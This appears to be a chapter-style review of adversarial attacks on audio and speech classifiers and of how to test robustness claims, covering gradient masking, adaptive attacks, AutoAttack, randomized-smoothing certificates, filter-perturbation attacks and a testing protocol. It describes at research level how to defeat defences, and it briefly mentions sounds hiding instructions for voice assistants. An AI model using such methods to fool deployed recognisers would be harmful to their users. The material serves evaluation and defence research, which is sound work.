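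But the filter works only if the attacker uses frequencies that it removes. The researchers also argue that an attacker's clip only has to sound plausible for the application, even if people can distinguish it from the original, which would make some attacks easier. In their listening test, 119 people first heard a few labelled examples. They rated an attack hidden in music abnormal 94% of the time, but rated two other attacks normal almost as often as clean recordings.

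The criticism is strongest for targeted attacks on devices in rooms, where the office experiment shows how misleading a simulation can be. It is weaker for a service that transcribes uploaded files, because no loudspeaker or room distorts the perturbation. If the service uses a fine-tuned public model, the attacker also has a close substitute for its weights. White-box experiments remain the right way to study what a model can withstand, but they don't measure how often someone could fool a product.

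Researchers in 2026 also studied sounds that hide instructions for voice assistants. The harm these instructions can cause depends partly on what the assistant has permission to do.

### What field tests can show

Tests in a real room capture effects that a simulation leaves out, and tests of a commercial service cover any filters and corrections its maker has added. But a failed attack is even harder to interpret than in a digital test, because a poor loudspeaker or unlucky positioning may have caused the failure.

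Samples are small because playback takes time. Yakura and Sakuma needed more than 18 hours for each combination of music and phrase. Even without selection, ten successes in ten playbacks could come from a true success rate as low as 69%. Repeating the same clip in the same place does not show how it would perform in other rooms.

Researchers testing a commercial service usually can't tell which part of it produced the wrong transcript. The service may have reduced noise in the audio before it reached the recogniser, and a language model may have corrected the text afterwards. Researchers also can't access the recogniser's internal vectors to train probes on them, so these tests can't show how much of the original sentence the model still represented internally.

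Yu and colleagues' success rates, from a 2023 paper, may also be out of date. The team assumed that the recognisers would stay the same over time, but a company can replace its model without announcing it. A service they tested may now run a completely different model under the same name.

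## How to test a claim of robustness

A claim that a keyword classifier has 85% robust accuracy covers every perturbation within some limit, and nobody can try them all. Even if an attacker could only raise or lower each of the 16,000 samples in a one-second clip by one unit, or leave it alone, the number of possible perturbations would have more than 7,600 digits.

The true robust accuracy is the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The best attack found gives an upper limit, since any clip it causes to be mislabeled is not robust. The lower limit is the share of clips for which researchers can prove that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. If attacks succeed on 600 of 1,000 clips and proofs cover another 150, the robust accuracy on these clips is between 15% and 40%, with 250 clips undecided.

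Most published robustness figures are upper limits. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) prefer proofs where possible, but say that the best unproven defences often seem orders of magnitude more robust than anything researchers can prove. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. A high upper limit may therefore mean only that the developer didn't search very hard for attacks.

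### When the attack has no gradient to follow

An attack can fail even when the model is weak. Yang and colleagues, for example, tried rounding every sample to a multiple of 256 as a defence. A tiny change to a sample usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. But larger changes still get through, and the perturbations that cause wrong labels still exist. This is called gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradients that attacks follow and so makes a weak model look robust.

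Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes and give a remedy for each:

- Some defences contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real step forwards but uses a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.
- Some defences make random changes to the clip or the network, so the gradient from one run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
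- Some defences run a long chain of computations, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control on its way back through them. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the other two, and the attacks did not disprove its claims.

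They also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds wrong labels that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't lead to more successes.

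None of these signs could appear if the white-box attack always found the best perturbation. Dompteur, the recogniser with masking filters, showed the third sign when an unlimited attack failed on all 50 clips, although replacing the recordings would have worked.

Any one of the five signs is a good reason to distrust a result, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that the result is right. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences mask gradients without showing the usual signs. They were objecting to the way some researchers had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound.

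### Attacks built for one defence

By 2020, nearly all developers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, nevertheless defeated all 13 of the defences they examined, and needed only techniques that were already well known. One defence combined several image classifiers that its developers had trained to make different mistakes. The original test used ten steps of PGD and gave a robust accuracy of about 48%. Tramèr and colleagues kept the same model and the same limit and improved the attack:

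| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps instead of 10 | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image, from random starts | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several attempts with that attack | 0% |

The different attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The developers had also used several attacks, but three were closely related to PGD, so when one failed the others were likely to fail too.

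The only audio defence among the 13 was Yang and colleagues' temporal dependency detector. Yang and colleagues' adaptive attack on it sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the attack must contain a mistake. In Tramèr and colleagues' version, the loss pushed the transcript of each part of the clip towards the beginning of the target phrase. Pushing it towards the beginning of the current full transcript instead would have made the two terms of the loss conflict, because that transcript keeps changing during the search. They optimised for splits at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the clip at once, and the attack also worked for the splits in between.

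The perturbation needed a median peak of 46 units on the 16-bit scale to fool both the recogniser and the detector, compared with 41 to fool the recogniser alone, so the detector forced the attacker to raise the peak by only about 1 decibel.

Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own, so labelling an attack "adaptive" is not enough. For one of the 13 defences they examined, the developers' adaptive attack left an accuracy of about 57%, compared with 63.4% for an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues saw this small difference as a warning, since knowing about a defence should help an attacker much more.

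An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, but the defender may keep some things secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise for every clip meets both conditions. A fixed list of numbers that the system adds to its scores fails the second, because an attacker could find it by comparing the scores with those of an undefended copy.

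### Standard attacks as a minimum

Image researchers now have a standard set of attacks, AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes as the current standard tool of RobustBench, a widely used ranking of robust models. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack combines four attacks: two forms of PGD that adjust their own settings, one that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one called Square, which searches at random without using gradients. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that many models that had seemed reliable did much worse when AutoAttack's developers tested them.

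AutoAttack prevents the most common mistakes, such as stopping too early. But it doesn't account for a particular system's codec or detector, so it is better as a minimum than as a complete test. It also requires a score for each label on a fixed list, so it would suit a keyword classifier, but a speech recogniser would need a different loss.

The choice of software library can also affect measured robustness. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on nine image networks. They plotted each network's accuracy against the size of the perturbation, combined the best results of all the attacks into one curve, and scored each attack by how close it came to that curve. A self-adjusting form of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. Details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss caused differences like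 these. A developer who used the second library would report a much higher robust accuracy for the same model.

When a developer runs several attacks, the right figure is the share of clips that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack. Suppose one attack succeeds on 40 clips out of 100 and another succeeds on 40 different clips. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but 20% against an attacker who tries both. Carlini and colleagues recommend this clip-by-clip count partly because it stops developers from claiming that a defence is stronger "against attack X" when X is a weak attack.

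### A guarantee from noisy copies

Proving anything about a large network is difficult because a perturbation can affect it in so many ways. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, get around this by proving something about a vote. The software makes many copies of a clip, adds fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each, and runs the classifier on all of them. The most common label becomes the output. If the classifier gives this label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation smaller than R can change the result of the vote:

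R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

R is the certified radius. A perturbation's size here is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of normally distributed values are less than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

The proof considers the worst classifier that would give the same p. Its decision boundary is flat, at right angles to the perturbation and at a distance of R from the clip. If a perturbation moves the clip towards that boundary by d, the probability of the original label falls to

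Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, this is 91% when d is 0.01, 63% when it is 0.02 and 50% when it is about 0.023. Beyond that, another label could win the vote. A real classifier may withstand larger changes, but Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

#### What the radius means for one second of speech

Take a one-second clip with an average level of 0.05. Its total size is 0.05 × √16,000, or about 6.3. Noise with a σ of 0.01 gives an SNR of 14 decibels. If 99% of the noisy copies get the label "stop", the radius is 0.01 × 2.33, or 0.023, and

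20 · log10(6.3 / 0.023) ≈ 49

The guarantee therefore covers perturbations about 49 decibels below the speech. For this, the classifier has to tolerate random noise only 14 decibels below the speech, because random noise spreads over all 16,000 dimensions while the worst perturbation puts all its energy in one direction. Covering perturbations 30 decibels below the speech with the same p would require a σ of about 0.086, and the classifier would have to recognise 99% of the copies with noise louder than the speech.

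For a ten-second clip at the same level and with the same noise, the guarantee covers only perturbations at least 59 decibels below the speech. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images compensate for this by tolerating more noise. A ten-second siren might also tolerate more noise, but adding nine seconds of background to a keyword wouldn't help the classifier recognise it.

More noise gives a larger radius but usually causes more mistakes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed the correct label for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 but only 12% at a radius of 3. The extra noise used for the larger radius also lowered accuracy without an attack from 67% to 44%.

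Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it from the votes and uses a cautious lower limit. With 10,000 copies and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote shows only that p is at least 99.93%, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the maximum to only about 3.8σ.

#### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier, and only for clips that someone has certified. It does not cover changes outside the radius, however natural they sound. The sign-flipped clip, for instance, differs from the original by more than 500 times the radius in the example.

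A certificate doesn't prove that the label is correct. Shadow Attack, which *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes, changes an image by more than the certified limit, but in a way that is hard to see. The classifier then gives the altered image a wrong label and a certificate. The certificate is still valid, because small further changes wouldn't alter the wrong label.

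Randomised smoothing can also help where its guarantee hardly applies. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which tested systems that recognise speakers, reports that smoothing worked well against attacks that limit how much each sample can change. In the example, the certificate covers such attacks only if no sample changes by more than about 0.00018, so the result is only experimental evidence.

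### A certificate for the waveform or for the spectrogram

The certified radius measures distance in whatever representation the software adds noise to. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that for audio this could be the waveform, the spectrogram or some later representation. A radius around a log-mel spectrogram doesn't translate into a radius around the waveform, because the conversion isn't linear and discards information. Two systems with the same radius may therefore have very different guarantees.

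Park and colleagues compared the options on one-second keyword clips and five-second recordings of everyday sounds. The table gives the percentage of clips with a correct vote and a certified radius above zero.

| Noise added to | σ | Keywords | Everyday sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 0.02 | 92.1 | 65.5 |
| Log-mel spectrogram | 0.02 | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| Waveform | 0.0025 | 92.3 | 68.7 |
| Waveform, then clipped to between −1 and 1 | 0.0025 | 80.1 | 53.7 |

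The percentages for the spectrogram and waveform versions measure protection against different changes, so the spectrogram version's lead of about 3 percentage points on everyday sounds does not show that it protects better. A developer worried about someone adding sound to a recording needs a certificate for the waveform.

Clipping explains the last row more simply than a change in the guarantee does. The recordings had an average level of 1, so clipping them at 1 cut off much of the sound, a change more than 200 times as large as the noise. The certificate is still valid, but it now covers the classifier and the clipping step together, so it is misleading unless the finished product also clips its input.

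The median radius for the waveform was 0.007996 for both kinds of sound when σ was 0.0025. That is 3.2σ, the highest value possible with 10,000 votes, so the equal medians don't show that the classifiers were equally robust. As an SNR, this radius was 84 decibels for the keywords and 91 for the everyday sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to the energy of the waveforms. All the clips had the same average level, so the extra energy comes from the length of the everyday sounds. A five-second clip has five times as much energy as a one-second keyword, a difference of 7 decibels.

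With the largest σ, the median certificate for keywords covered perturbations 66 decibels below the speech. If the speech has an average level of 0.05 and the perturbation is spread evenly over the clip, it would typically change each sample by less than one unit on the 16-bit scale. Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper with perturbations 35 to 40 decibels below the speech. Whisper is a different kind of model, but the comparison gives an idea of how far current certificates for sound are from the attacks researchers usually study.

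Park and colleagues recommend that every certificate for audio state what the noise was added to, how the volume was set, the radius both as a number and relative to the signal, and any processing applied after the noise. These details are easy to report, and readers can't interpret the guarantee without them.

### Attacks that resemble a different microphone

A microphone or a room makes some frequencies stronger and others weaker, which may change a recording by much more than a certified radius. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that imitates this. It multiplies each frequency band of the mel spectrogram by its own factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which stays the same for the whole clip. The attacker therefore controls only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the model.

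If the spectrogram contains energies, an ε of 0.1 changes each band by less than half a decibel, which few people would notice. Raising every band by 10%, for example, is the same as turning up the volume slightly. But this perturbation is only about 26 decibels below the original, and the worked certificate covers only perturbations at least 49 decibels below it.

The experiments tested PaSST, an audio transformer, and CNN14, a convolutional network, on everyday sounds, spoken keywords and musical instruments. The attack adapts PGD to search for the factors. It reduced accuracy considerably even with a small ε, and did significantly better than a random search in every case except CNN14 on instruments. Adversarial training made PaSST more robust to these filters, but it slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary clips and took up to ten times as long as normal training. The benefit declined when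 the attack used a larger ε than the training.

In the experiments by Dettmer and colleagues, an attacker with an ε of 1 can set every factor to zero, which silences the clip and reduces the model's accuracy to chance. Neither PGD nor the random search found this solution reliably, so the true robust accuracy must be lower than the measured one, at least for large ε. The researchers acknowledge that attack results give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and they suggest using verification tools to prove guarantees for filters. They also say that the perturbed clips sound more natural than those from conventional attacks, but leave a listening test for later work.

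### A protocol for audio

Carlini and colleagues warn against following any checklist mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item. With that caution, a test of an audio model should include at least these steps:

1. *State the attacker's aim, knowledge and limit before the test.* The aim might be any wrong label or one particular label. The attacker might know everything or have only the ability to query the system, and might submit files or have to use a loudspeaker. Without these details, no experiment could contradict the claim.
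2. *Give the limit in audible as well as numerical terms.* A signal-to-noise ratio for the whole clip should come with one for the quiet parts and with the playback volume. Listeners should compare attacked clips with their originals, with some identical pairs as a baseline.
3. *Attack the whole system.* This includes any filter, codec, detector or cleaning model, such as WaveGuard's alterations or AudioPure's diffusion model. If part of the system is random, the attack should average over the randomness.
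4. *Increase the effort until it stops helping.* The tester should vary the step size and the starting points, then double the number of steps and check that the success rate stays the same. At least one attack should work without gradients, and another should transfer from an undefended copy of the model. For each clip, the worst result counts.
5. *Plot accuracy against the size of the perturbation.* The curve should continue until the attack always succeeds. If it levels off earlier, the attack is failing for some other reason than the limit.
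6. *Report accuracy on ordinary clips, and the uncertainty.* If a system rejects suspicious clips, the report should include how many ordinary ones it rejects. With 1,000 test clips, a robust accuracy of 12% has a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. That margin covers the choice of clips but not the possibility of a better attack, which is often the larger uncertainty.

These steps test only the label. A claim about what the model or the listener hears needs further measurements, ideally on the same clips. A probe trained on ordinary recordings can measure how much information survives at several layers, and swapping part of a vector can test whether the model uses that information. Metamers, which don't involve an attack, can test perceptual fidelity. Listeners should report separately which word they hear and whether they notice a difference. Averaging the results into one "robustness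 score" would hide cases where they conflict.

### One invented case

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer adds a rounding step to a classifier that recognizes ten keywords and claims 85% robust accuracy against a white-box attacker, for perturbations at least 30 decibels below the speech. The developer tested it on 1,000 clips with ordinary PGD. An independent team uses the same clips and the same limit, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy falls to 12%. A probe in a middle layer, trained only on ordinary clips, still identifies the original word in 70% of the attacked clips, and listeners identify it in 96%.

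The claim of 85% robust accuracy is false. PGD left 85% of the labels correct, so the developer may still report that result for an attacker who ignores the rounding. The new result shows only that robust accuracy on these clips is at most 12%, and without a certificate it could be as low as zero.

It is still unclear whether the rounding helps at all. If the same team, with the same effort, reduces the undefended classifier to 3%, the rounding may provide a small benefit, or the smooth approximation may just make the search harder. More steps and restarts would help show which.

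The claim that people can still recognise the words after an attack holds if they do about as well on the original recordings. If they identify 97% of the originals and a similar share of the altered ones, the attack has hardly affected their recognition. Their answers don't show whether they can hear the perturbation.

The claim that information about the word survives also holds for many of the clips. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Even if the probe was right on all 120 clips that the classifier labelled correctly, it must have been right on at least 580 of the 880 mislabelled clips. So the original word could still be decoded from the middle of the network for about two-thirds or more of the mislabelled clips.

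The 70% is a lower limit on what survived this attack, because a better probe might decode the word from more of these clips. It is also an upper limit on what the probe can decode under the worst attack, because a different attack, aimed at the middle layer, might leave less for it to decode. The developer therefore couldn't replace the classifier's output with the probe's and advertise a robust accuracy of 70%, since an attacker would then target the probe.

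The evidence doesn't show that the classifier recognized the word but output the wrong label, because the team hasn't swapped part of the middle layer's vectors to test whether the classifier uses the information the probe found there.

The similar-looking figures of 70% and 96% also don't show that the classifier hears roughly as people do. The probe learned to extract the word from labelled examples, while the listeners used their own hearing, so the difference between the percentages doesn't measure how closely the classifier's hearing matches theirs. The classifier's labels are evidence against the claim, because they differ for pairs of clips in which people hear the same word. To find out how far people hear differences between clips that the classifier treats as the same, the team would have to synthesise metamers and ask people what they hear.
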